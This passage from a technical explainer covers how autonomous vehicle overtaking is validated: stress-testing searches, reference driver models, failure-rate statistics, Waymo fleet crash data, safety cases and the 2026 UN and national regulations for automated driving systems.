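With 700 m of clear road and the speeds of the running example, the score is 100 m. Raising the oncoming car's speed by 5 m/s lowers the score to 40 m. Raising the truck's speed by only 1 m/s lowers it to −50 m, because the pass then takes 15 s instead of 12 s. An optimiser that compares these results will vary the truck's speed first. A test that reports only "crash" or "no crash" would report "no crash" for both of the first two runs, so the optimiser could not tell that the second was closer to a crash.

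Several kinds of optimiser can search for high-risk scenarios. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next scenario. Evolutionary algorithms combine and alter the scenarios with the worst scores. Karunakaran and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which a network proposes all five values before each run. The reward is larger when the car spends longer within the RSS distance of the pedestrian, when the two end up closer together, and when they collide. In tests on the emergency braking function of the CARLA driving simulator, the search converged on a high-risk scenario.

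A graded score is also useful for comparing controllers. If one controller completes an overtake with 200 m to spare and another with 2 m, neither has crashed, but at a closing speed of 50 m/s the second was 0.04 s from a collision. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Trajectory Is Safer?*, propose a risk score between 0 and 1 that reflects how closely and for how long a vehicle approached an unsafe state. It compares the time available with a required safety time, which depends on reaction time, closing speed and braking. In comparisons of four planners, the score showed differences that did not appear in collision counts. The score is harder to validate than a collision count because recordings don't include the true risk of a near miss.

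### The most likely way to fail

The worst possible scenario may be so improbable that it hardly matters. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore searches for the most likely path to a failure. At every time step, the method chooses a disturbance x, such as a change in another driver's acceleration. Among all sequences that end in a failure, it looks for the one with the highest total

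log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(x_T)

where p is the assumed probability (or probability density) of each disturbance. Because the total is a sum over time steps, reinforcement learning can use each term as a reward.

Suppose the oncoming car crashes into the ego vehicle if it gains 3 m/s within 6 s. Its acceleration in each second follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5 m/s². A single second at 3 m/s² would cause the crash, but so would 6 s at 0.5 m/s². The second sequence is about 3 million times as likely, so the method would return that one. This result depends on the assumed distribution, in which the acceleration in each second is independent of the acceleration in the previous second.

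Lee applied the method to a prototype collision avoidance system for aircraft, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended it to cars. In that paper, deep reinforcement learning was more efficient than an older tree search and found failures that were more likely to occur. But Corso, Du and colleagues report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) that the original method tends to find crashes the tested car could not have avoided, and to find the same kind of failure repeatedly. They added knowledge about driving to the reward, which produced a larger and more varied set of failures.

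A search that finds no failure is weak evidence of safety, because it may have stopped too early or followed the score in the wrong direction. For example, a controller might abort early when a truck accelerates gently, which improves the score, but abort too late when the truck accelerates hard. A search guided by that score may never try the harder acceleration. Verification of a network, by contrast, covers every input in the chosen set. Karunakaran and colleagues acknowledge that falsification provides no statistical argument for safety. Finding crashes does not give a crash rate either. If half of a search's runs end in a crash, that reflects how well the search works, and the vehicle might crash very rarely in ordinary traffic.

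### Crashes that a careful driver would avoid

Suppose an oncoming car swerves into the ego vehicle's lane from 20 m away. At a closing speed of 50 m/s, the cars collide after 0.4 s, whatever the ego vehicle does. A search that rewards collisions will find many such cases, which are useless for assessing the controller. To exclude them, testers can rerun the scenario with a model of a careful human driver in place of the system. If the model avoids the crash, the system should have avoided it too.

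UN Regulation 157 uses this comparison for automated lane keeping systems, which can drive on motorways at up to 130 km/h. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that two driver models separate preventable from unpreventable scenarios in three types of motorway event: a vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals another, or the vehicle ahead brakes.

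*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes the first model, proposed by Japanese experts, as based on reaction time. Suppose such a driver reacts after 1 s and then brakes at 6 m/s². The ego vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s when a car at 15 m/s cuts in. The gap shrinks by 10 m during the reaction time and by another 8 m until the speeds match, so the model driver avoids a crash if the gap was more than about 18 m. A system therefore fails if it crashes after a car cuts in 25 m ahead, but not if the car cuts in 12 m ahead, because the model driver would crash too. With a reaction time of 0.75 s, the model driver would need a gap of about 16 m.

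The second model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, starts to brake gently before a crash is imminent. It calculates two danger scores between 0 and 1. The proactive score P reflects whether the car could still stop if the other vehicle braked hard, and the critical score C reflects whether the vehicles will collide if they keep their current accelerations. The model then brakes at

P × comfortable braking, if C = 0

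comfortable braking + C × (maximum braking − comfortable braking), if C > 0

If comfortable braking is 3 m/s² and maximum braking is 6 m/s², then P = 0.5 with C = 0 gives braking of 1.5 m/s², and C = 0.5 gives 4.5 m/s². A reaction delay and a limit on how quickly braking can build up make the response more realistic.

These models are conventions, and the choice of model affects the test result. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) examined the three types of event and found that the way testers parameterise a scenario also affects the result, and that the size of this effect depends on the driver model and the test criteria.

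### Searching for crashes that count

*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) combines failure search with the reference drivers. Its system, CARS, controls one nearby vehicle and tries to make it collide with the car under test. CARS rates the threat from every surrounding vehicle at each step, and switches control to another vehicle if that vehicle has been the greater threat for five steps in a row. The attacking vehicle first learns realistic motion from recorded traffic, then learns to cause conflicts through reinforcement learning.

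After each collision, the team replays the attacker's exact trajectory and replaces the tested car's response with that of a reference driver. They attribute the collision to the tested system if

the system crashes and the reference driver does not

The table compares CARS with three other methods on recorded city traffic. The last column gives the average share of time steps in which the attacker exceeded limits on acceleration, jerk or sideways acceleration.

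| Method | Attributable, Fuzzy Safety Model | Attributable, Japanese model | Attributable, RSS | Infeasible motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% | 36.39% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% | 12.94% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% | 73.08% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% | 0.04% |

Most crashes from the older methods were therefore poor evidence against the tested planner. All three references would have avoided 73.8 per cent of the CARS crashes, and none would have avoided 2.2 per cent. For the remaining 24 per cent, the verdict depends on which reference is used. Without retraining, attribution under the Fuzzy Safety Model fell to 76.4 per cent on Chinese highways and 57.5 per cent at German roundabouts.

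These percentages are shares of the crashes that CARS produced, so they do not measure how often the planner would crash in normal traffic. CARS also controls only one attacker at a time, and all road users in the tests are vehicles.

The larger problem for overtaking is that the reference drivers only brake. Xiao and colleagues replay the tested car on its original path and change only its speed. Suppose a controller pulls out to pass a truck with 400 m of clear road, never aborts and hits an oncoming car. On the same path, the reference driver might brake to a stop in the oncoming lane, where the replayed oncoming car would hit it too. The check would then classify the crash as unavoidable, although a careful driver would have stayed behind the truck. A reference driver for overtaking must also decide when to pull out and when to return.

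### From clean runs to a failure rate

To estimate a rate, testers have to draw scenarios as often as they occur on the road. Suppose each overtake ends in a crash with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n overtakes without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is only 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Showing that a controller crashes in fewer than one in 10,000 overtakes takes about 30,000 crash-free runs. A crash during the test increases the number of runs needed but does not rule out such a rate.

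| Crashes during the test | Runs needed for a bound of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 105,000 |

Simulating 30,000 overtakes of 12 s each takes 100 hours on one computer running in real time. On the road, a car that overtakes once every 20 km would have to drive 600,000 km to complete as many. The simulated runs must differ in the ways that real overtakes do. If a simulator is deterministic, repeating the same scenario 30,000 times provides no more evidence than running it once.

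The same rule explains a well-known estimate by the research organisation RAND. US drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, RAND calculated in 2016 that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate this rate with 95 per cent confidence. This distance is 3 divided by the rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover it.

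Showing that automated cars are safer than human drivers takes much more driving if the difference is small. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) quotes a RAND figure of 5 billion miles to show a 20 per cent improvement. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 55 deaths and the automated cars about 44. Random variation in a count of 44 is typically about 7, so a difference of 11 is only just large enough to be convincing. The paper objects that such estimates use a normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, though this matters less for a test with 44 deaths than for one with two or three.

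RAND's calculation also ignores everything engineers know about a car before it drives. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a system-safety mailing list, argues for asking how much the driving adds to earlier evidence. Suppose earlier evidence leaves a 10 per cent chance that a controller crashes once in 1,000 overtakes, and a 90 per cent chance that it crashes once in a million. After 3,000 overtakes without a crash, the probability of the higher rate falls to about 0.6 per cent. But this result assumes that these are the only two possible rates. A controller that crashes once in 10,000 overtakes would also complete 3,000 without a crash about three times out of four.

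### Testing dangerous situations more often

Most overtakes are uneventful, so drawing them at their natural frequency wastes many runs. Importance sampling draws dangerous scenarios more often and corrects for this afterwards. Let f(x) be the probability of scenario x on the road and g(x) its probability in the test. After N runs, the estimated crash rate is

(1/N) × sum of c(xᵢ) × f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ)

where c(xᵢ) is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise.

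Suppose one oncoming driver in 1,000 is speeding, and the controller crashes in 10 per cent of these cases and in no others. The true crash rate is then one in 10,000. If testers make half of all oncoming drivers speed, each of these runs gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. In 1,000 runs, about 500 drivers speed and 50 runs end in a crash:

50 × 0.002/1,000 = 1/10,000

Sampling at natural frequencies would take about 500,000 runs to estimate the rate as precisely.

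Without the weights, the same test would give a crash rate of 5 per cent. Karunakaran, Worrall and Nebot (2020), in *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles*, omit this weighting. They trained a simulated pedestrian to provoke failures and then divided the number of successful runs by the total. This share depends on how well the pedestrian has learned to provoke failures, so it does not estimate how often the vehicle would succeed on the road.

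Importance sampling can also miss failures the testers did not expect. Suppose the truck accelerates in one real overtake out of 100, and the controller crashes in 10 per cent of these cases too. The true crash rate is then 11 in 10,000. If the test includes an accelerating truck in only one run out of 10,000, there is a 99 per cent chance that 1,000 runs contain no such crash, and the estimate stays near one in 10,000. In the remaining 1 per cent of tests, a single crash with a weight of 100 raises the estimate to about 10 per cent. The method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates are correct on average over many tests, but almost every test would greatly underestimate the crash rate.

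In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) used data on natural driving to train simulated background vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments. Most moments in traffic are harmless and teach these vehicles little, so the method removes them from the training data and connects the critical ones. The team then tested a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, surrounded by simulated vehicles. The method sped up the evaluation by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000 without biasing the failure-rate estimate.

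Later work has tried to learn more from each test. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2026 method by Qian and colleagues for choosing test cases, and their system, CARS, adds a check on which crashes were avoidable. This check complements a failure rate but cannot replace it, because CARS does not weight crashes by how often the situations that lead to them occur.

### What limits a simulated failure rate

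A simulated failure rate applies to the road only if the simulator predicts when the real car would crash. If the real brakes are weaker than the simulated ones, an abort that succeeds in the simulator may fail on the road. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) reviews 110 studies on rare, high-risk test cases and lists the gap between simulated and real driving as one of the recurring limitations. It also notes that industry leaders keep much of their method secret, which makes their simulated results hard for outsiders to assess.

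Developers can check a simulator by repeating some of its scenarios on a test track. If the outcomes agree in all of 60 tests, by the rule of 3/n they could still disagree in up to 5 per cent of overtakes, which is 500 times the target rate of one in 10,000. Comparing braking distances, positions and sensor readings provides more information than comparing outcomes, but the comparison still has to include the rare situations that contribute most to the estimate.

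The estimate also depends on the assumed frequency of each situation. Suppose developers recorded 10,000 real overtakes and found a speeding oncoming driver in ten of them. The true share could plausibly be from 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. The crash rate in the example above could therefore be from half to almost twice the estimate, and further simulation would not narrow this range.

The list will omit some situations, such as a tractor pulling out of a field during the overtake. If unlisted situations occur in one overtake out of 1,000 and half of them end in a crash, they add five crashes per 10,000 overtakes, which alone is five times the target. Recorded overtakes can provide an upper bound on how often unlisted situations occur, just as crash-free runs provide one on the crash rate. If 3,000 recorded overtakes all fit the listed scenarios, the share of unlisted ones is below one in 1,000 with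 95 per cent confidence.

A software update weakens evidence from the previous version. Karunakaran, Worrall and Nebot make this point about road miles, and the mailing-list post on prior evidence describes "invariance of everything" as the best possible case. An update that improves cone detection might also change how the system detects a distant car. Developers can repeat 30,000 simulated overtakes in an hour on 100 computers, but they cannot quickly repeat 275 million miles of driving. Lee's differential adaptive stress testing helps with updates because it searches for failures that occur in one version of the system but not the other.

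If developers repair every failure in a set of test scenarios and run the same set again, a clean result shows that the repairs work. They cannot apply the 3/n rule to that result because they fitted the software to those scenarios, so they need fresh scenarios to estimate the failure rate again.

### Crash rates of driverless fleets

Fleet data avoid some of these problems because they come from cars in real traffic, including situations that test designers did not list. Waymo found that over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes with any reported injury than human drivers, and 95 per cent fewer with a serious injury or death. The comparison covers surface streets in five areas, leaves out freeways and counts crashes regardless of fault.

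The distance is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but it does not meet RAND's test, which requires driving that far without any deaths. Waymo reports deaths and serious injuries as one category, and its figures imply about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The miles were also driven with many software versions and exclude freeway driving, which the national death rate includes.

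Waymo adjusts the human crash figures because drivers do not report every crash to the police. It assumes that 32 per cent of injury crashes are missing from the records. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent, instead of 82. The comparison is also with average drivers, some of whom are drunk or tired. The careful and competent driver described in Regulation 157 would be a stricter standard.

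An independent analysis by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), supports the overall result. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo cars had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind that people typically report to the police. The reduction in reportable crashes was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4 per cent higher than for human drivers, though the sample was small. The researchers had to judge from written descriptions which crashes a person would have reported, and they could not calculate rates for other companies, which do not publish their driverless mileage.

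An overall crash rate gives little information about any single manoeuvre. Waymo's breakdown of airbag-deployment crashes shows how much the results differ by crash type.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 241 | 12 |
| Front to rear | 57 | 34 |
| Single vehicle | 54 | 0 |
| Two vehicles, sideways contact | 23 | 3 |
| Head-on | 13 | 9 |

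Head-on crashes are the main danger in an overtake, and the difference between Waymo's rate and the human rate for these crashes is not statistically significant. If the two rates were equal, Waymo's cars would have nine or fewer such crashes by chance about one time in six. The data are compatible with a true rate between a third of the human rate and about 30 per cent above it. The lead researcher at IIHS told Claims Journal that Waymo also had the advantage in head-on collisions, but the IIHS study contained only 64 driverless crashes of all types.

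The head-on figures include cases where another driver crossed into the Waymo car's lane, and they do not show how often Waymo's cars overtook anyone. If the cars had used the oncoming lane to pass once every 1,000 miles, they would have done so about 271,000 times. The crash rate would then be one in 30,000 passes if all nine crashes had happened during them, and the upper bound would be about one in 90,000 if none had. Most such passes in a city would be around parked or slow vehicles at much lower speeds, so even an exact count would provide little evidence about overtaking a truck at 25 m/s, as in the running example.

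## The safety case and approval for the road

Before a car may overtake by itself on public roads, someone has to combine the proofs, test results and fleet data into one argument, usually a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls the safety case the "center of gravity" of new UN rules for automated vehicles.

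### A short safety case for overtaking

A safety case starts with a claim about the whole vehicle. The developer splits this claim into sub-claims until a proof, a test or a record can support each one directly. The developer also explains why the sub-claims together establish the main claim, and lists the assumptions this argument relies on.

Consider a function that overtakes trucks on straight, dry rural roads in daylight. A learned controller drives, and a safety layer checks each command and can finish the pass or abort it. The sensors have a range of 300 m. The main claim could be that at most ten in a million overtakes end in a collision, with five sub-claims:

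1. As long as the assumptions hold, the safety layer prevents collisions with the truck and with oncoming traffic. The evidence is an induction proof.
2. The assumptions fail so rarely that the resulting crashes stay within the target. The evidence comes from measurements, track tests and simulation.
3. The software and hardware behave as the proof describes. The evidence comes from code verification and tests with deliberate faults.
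4. The vehicle can handle hazards that the proof leaves out, such as a closed lane or a queue of cars behind the truck. The evidence comes from scenario-based tests and from limits on where the function may operate.
5. The evidence stays valid after release, because the developer monitors the fleet and repeats the affected work after each update.

The proof needs a number for each assumption. Suppose the brakes deliver at least 3.6 m/s², oncoming cars drive at no more than 30 m/s, the measured distance is wrong by at most 5 m, and the layer decides ten times a second. The ego vehicle then needs up to 278 m of clear road to finish or abort the manoeuvre safely, and this distance is within the sensor range. The table shows an illustrative division of the ten permitted crashes among the assumptions.

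| Assumption | Crashes allowed per million overtakes | Who checks it before release | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors detect every oncoming car within 300 m, to within 5 m | 4 | A test team that did not train the detector | Log every car first detected at a shorter distance |
| Brakes deliver at least 3.6 m/s² | 2 | Brake engineers, with repeat tests by an outside laboratory | Compare commanded and measured braking |
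| Oncoming cars drive at no more than 30 m/s | 1 | Safety team, from roadside speed measurements | Log the speed of every oncoming car |
| The truck holds its speed during the pass | 1 | Safety team, from recorded overtakes | Log the truck's speed during every pass |
| The safety layer responds within 0.1 s | 1 | Independent software assessor | Record every late response |
| No unlisted situation occurs | 1 | Outside auditor, from fresh recordings | Review every abort and emergency stop |

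The proof of the safety layer treats the learned controller as a black box, so the controller has no separate row. Learned perception has the largest share because no proof limits how often a detector misses a car.

An assumption can fail without causing a crash. If one oncoming driver in 1,000 exceeds 30 m/s, up to one in 1,000 of those encounters can end in a crash without going over the share of one per million. If the fleet's logs later show that three drivers in 1,000 exceed that speed, the expected number of crashes triples and the safety case no longer supports its main claim. The developer could raise the assumed speed to 35 m/s, but the ego vehicle would then need 307 m of clear road, which is more than it can see, so it would have to stop overtaking under these conditions.

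A developer that writes the safety case for its own product may overlook evidence against it. The Center for Auto Safety, a US consumer group, therefore asks in its *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025) whether the safety case has passed an audit by competent, independent auditors.

### Standards for learned components

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover different causes of the same crash. ISO 26262 covers faults in hardware and software, such as a broken connector that stops the radar from reporting an oncoming motorcycle. ISO 21448 covers hazards that occur without a fault, such as when the radar works as designed but cannot distinguish the motorcycle from the background. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on machine learning, which applies if a neural network misses the motorcycle because its training data contained too few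 motorcycles.

Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* why these documents are not enough for a car that drives without supervision. Their framework supported the development and approval of BMW's first Level 3 system, which lets the driver look away from the road in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h.

Under ISO 26262, engineers identify hazards, assign each one an integrity level and derive safety requirements. The standard treats the intended behaviour as safe and covers only departures from it. If the specification does not require the car to slow down for potholes, driving into one at full speed does not count as a malfunction. The standard also calls for engineers to resolve every error they find, but a perception system always has some errors left. Werling and colleagues give the example of requiring a system to detect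 every pedestrian within 50 m, with a distance error of at most 1 m. Further engineering work makes violations of this requirement rarer but never rules them out.

ISO 21448 fits perception better because it puts more weight on traffic scenarios and extends into the operating phase. It suggests dividing a risk limit for the vehicle into performance targets for its components, but Werling and colleagues find it vague on how to do this. ISO/PAS 8800 focuses more on the data and training tools than on the code, and it assumes the component targets are already set.

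In driver assistance, the driver fills much of this gap. Engineers can limit a lane-keeping system's steering force so that a fault never overpowers the driver, who then corrects any smaller error. A car that overtakes without supervision has no driver ready to correct it.

AMLAS, a method from the University of York for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems, gives a more detailed procedure for the learned component. It has six stages: defining the component's role, setting its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces evidence and a part of the safety argument. For the detector in the overtaking function, the requirement could be a maximum miss rate for oncoming cars within 300 m. The data stage would check that the recordings include enough motorcycles, low sun and dark backgrounds. The verification data must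 be separate from the training data. AMLAS starts from safety requirements for the whole system, so someone must first decide how many misses the vehicle can tolerate.

### Dividing a risk target among the parts

Werling and colleagues use redundancy to connect component failures to the risk for the whole vehicle. In their example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors (camera, lidar and radar) detect one. A single sensor error can therefore neither prevent braking nor trigger it. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. The team estimates each miss rate as (misses + 1)/(encounters + 2), which gives 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the misses are independent, the probability that at least two sensors fail is

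p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

or about one in 91,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing only the complete system would take about 100,000 successful stops, or 100 times as many encounters.

The same formula can divide a target among sensors. The overtaking function may have four crashes per million overtakes because of missed cars. If every miss causes a crash and the three sensors are equally good, each may miss the oncoming car in a fraction q of overtakes, where

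3q² ≈ 0.000004, so q ≈ 1/870

By the 3/n rule, showing this for each sensor takes about 2,600 encounters without a miss. Showing the combined rate directly would take 750,000.

Most of this saving depends on the misses being independent. If low sun and a wet road together cause two sensors to miss at once in one overtake out of 10,000, the function far exceeds its four crashes per million. Yet there is a 77 per cent chance that 2,600 encounters would not include any such case. The smaller test can therefore support the individual miss rates but not the assumption that the misses are independent. Werling and colleagues assume independence only for a first analysis, and their framework includes a separate step for dependent failures.

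The full framework applies this approach to each hazard scenario. Engineers estimate how often the scenario occurs, how the components perform in it and how severe a collision would be. They then simulate many random combinations of these values to estimate the remaining risk, and use sensitivity analysis to find which uncertainties affect it most. The numbers in the example are illustrative, so they are not evidence of BMW's actual failure rates. An overtake would be harder than a traffic jam, where the car drives slowly and can usually stop in its lane.

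### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for two sets of rules with the same technical basis. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals, while Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement without mutual recognition. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes a global regulation of this kind as a non-binding template that countries can choose to adopt. According to the session report in *ADS* (2026), from the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, the United States, China, the European Union and nine other parties voted for the global regulation, and three abstained.

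Unless more than a fifth of the parties object, Regulation No. 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027, six months after the United Nations (2026) notified them on 30 July.

Both sets of rules cover systems that perform the whole driving task, including Level 3 systems that sometimes hand control back to a driver. The manufacturer must:

- operate an audited safety management system, which covers how the company finds and handles hazards throughout the vehicle's life;
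- submit a safety case for the authority or its assessor to review;
- show that its simulations, track tests and road tests are credible, and document the limits of each simulation tool;
- monitor vehicles in service, report serious events and equip vehicles to store safety data.

The working group's Japanese co-chair told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Authorities can still run or request tests to confirm the manufacturer's evidence.

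For critical situations, the rules specify outcomes. The vehicle must avoid collisions with safety-relevant objects, obey traffic law and be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". According to a GlobalAutoRegs summary, proposed guidance would ask manufacturers to explain how they apply this standard and would not favour any approach. The choice of approach matters because, for 24 per cent of the crashes in Xiao and colleagues' tests, the reference drivers disagreed about whether the crash was avoidable.

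The UK Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) reports that some respondents found the "careful and competent" standard too low for machines that never get tired. Industry respondents replied that nobody had defined a higher standard or could measure one. The department proposes to keep the UN's standard, which it considers higher than average human driving.

When the system cannot continue, it must fall back to a "mitigated risk condition", normally a standstill. The manufacturer must also describe how the system responds to failures, for example with redundant or different systems. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance that the rules state when the vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or where it stops.

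This leaves open whether a car that abandons an overtake may stop in the oncoming lane. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in July 2026 the experts postponed work on the case where the chosen stopping place contributes to a collision. A safety case for overtaking should therefore exclude the oncoming lane as a planned stopping place, even if the general rules allow it.

The rules do not appear to require a formal proof. The UN, the US road safety regulator NHTSA, the law firm Sidley and the law firm blog Inside Global Tech describe the required evidence as tests, audits, documents and monitoring, and none mentions a proof. A manufacturer can include a proof in its safety case, but the authority would then have to assess whether the proof's assumptions match the vehicle, which takes different expertise from running a track test.

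### Monitoring and learned systems under the UN rules

Reports of crashes and injuries arrive only after the harm has occurred, but manufacturers can also track leading indicators, such as near misses or short gaps. The European Commission tested several of these indicators on driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance headway, the gap to the vehicle ahead, ranked a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving 88.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Because normal driving is far more common than crashes, most alarms from such an indicator could still be false. For the overtaking function, the number of times that clear road falls below 278 m would be a more direct indicator, because it shows how often the proof no longer applies.

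The working group has also started to consider end-to-end systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan pointed out in October 2026 that these systems' decisions are hard to inspect and reproduce, which makes it difficult to find the cause of an accident. Japan proposed identifying the problems first and then deciding whether such systems need their own requirements.

The Netherlands proposed an AI management system that would cover data, training, verification and changes to a model. One aim is to avoid a new approval for every model update. Skipping approval is easier to justify for a learned controller behind a separate safety layer, because the layer's proof still holds after the controller is retrained. Updates to the perception network are harder to exempt, since they can change the miss rates on which the safety case depends.

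### Rules in the EU, the United States and China

The EU has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles in a predefined area, vehicles on a fixed route between two places, and automated valet parking. The manufacturer of a shuttle for a rural route could in principle include overtaking in its application. The regulation does not cover a private car that overtakes on any road its owner chooses.

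The EU defines an unreasonable risk as one that is higher than for a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Unlike the UN standard, this definition does not specify a careful driver. The Commission combines performance requirements and tests with documentation from the manufacturer, because it considers the systems too complex to assess by tests alone.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds detailed tests for valet parking. In one test, the assessor places the smallest object the car must detect at up to eight positions, such as behind a curve or at the top of a ramp. The car must stop and then continue once the path is clear. The approval authority sets the pass/fail criteria and can request more scenarios. The tests are part of a plan to lift the annual limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type, starting with valet parking.

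Valet parking suits fixed tests much better than overtaking. A parking car drives at no more than 30 km/h and, braking at 4 m/s², can stop within about 9 m. The ego vehicle in the running example needs 78 m and may have nowhere safe to stop.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and Inside Global Tech found no federal safety rule for automated driving in force in May 2026. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that countries are expected to begin a national process for adopting a global regulation, but can decide not to adopt it once that process is complete. On 31 July, NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance. It plans separate chapters on topics such as safety cases, testing, work zones and emergency responders, and is accepting comments until 31 July 2027.

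| Rules | Legal force | Assessment | Role of fixed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Binding on countries that apply it, from January 2027 unless too many object | Approval authority | Limited |
| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Template for national rules | Depends on the country | Limited |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Binding for three uses | Approval authority or its technical service | Larger, especially for valet parking |
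| US guidance | Voluntary, in preparation | No federal approval before sale | Still open |

China has chosen a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026. It applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### Outcome-based rules and fixed tests

Outcome-based rules suit learned driving because no list of tests can include every dangerous situation. A manufacturer can also train a system to pass a published list without making it safer in other situations. Under a safety case, the manufacturer has to look for hazards specific to its own design and update the argument when the fleet encounters new ones. Industry groups add that this approach leaves room for new technology. For example, a rule written for separate perception and planning modules might not apply to an overtaking function built as an end-to-end network.

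The weakness is that the result depends on the assessor's judgement. Two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same safety case, and under the 1958 agreement the more lenient approval would count in the other country too. The UK has also pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment provision. Shared guidance should reduce these differences, but a phrase such as "competent and careful" will still be less precise than a measured distance.

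Fixed tests are easier to repeat and compare, and they don't depend on how well a manufacturer writes its argument. They can also expose basic failures quickly. For instance, a standard test with cones across a freeway lane might have revealed the problem that later led Waymo's cars into closed lanes. But a few successful runs don't show that the failure rate is low.

For overtaking, fixed tests are probably most useful for checking the assumptions in the safety case. An authority could drive a car towards the ego vehicle at 30 m/s and measure when the sensors first detect it. It could fit worn brakes and measure whether they still slow the car at 3.6 m/s². It could also deliberately break an assumption by having the truck accelerate during the pass, and check whether the ego vehicle still gets back to its lane.
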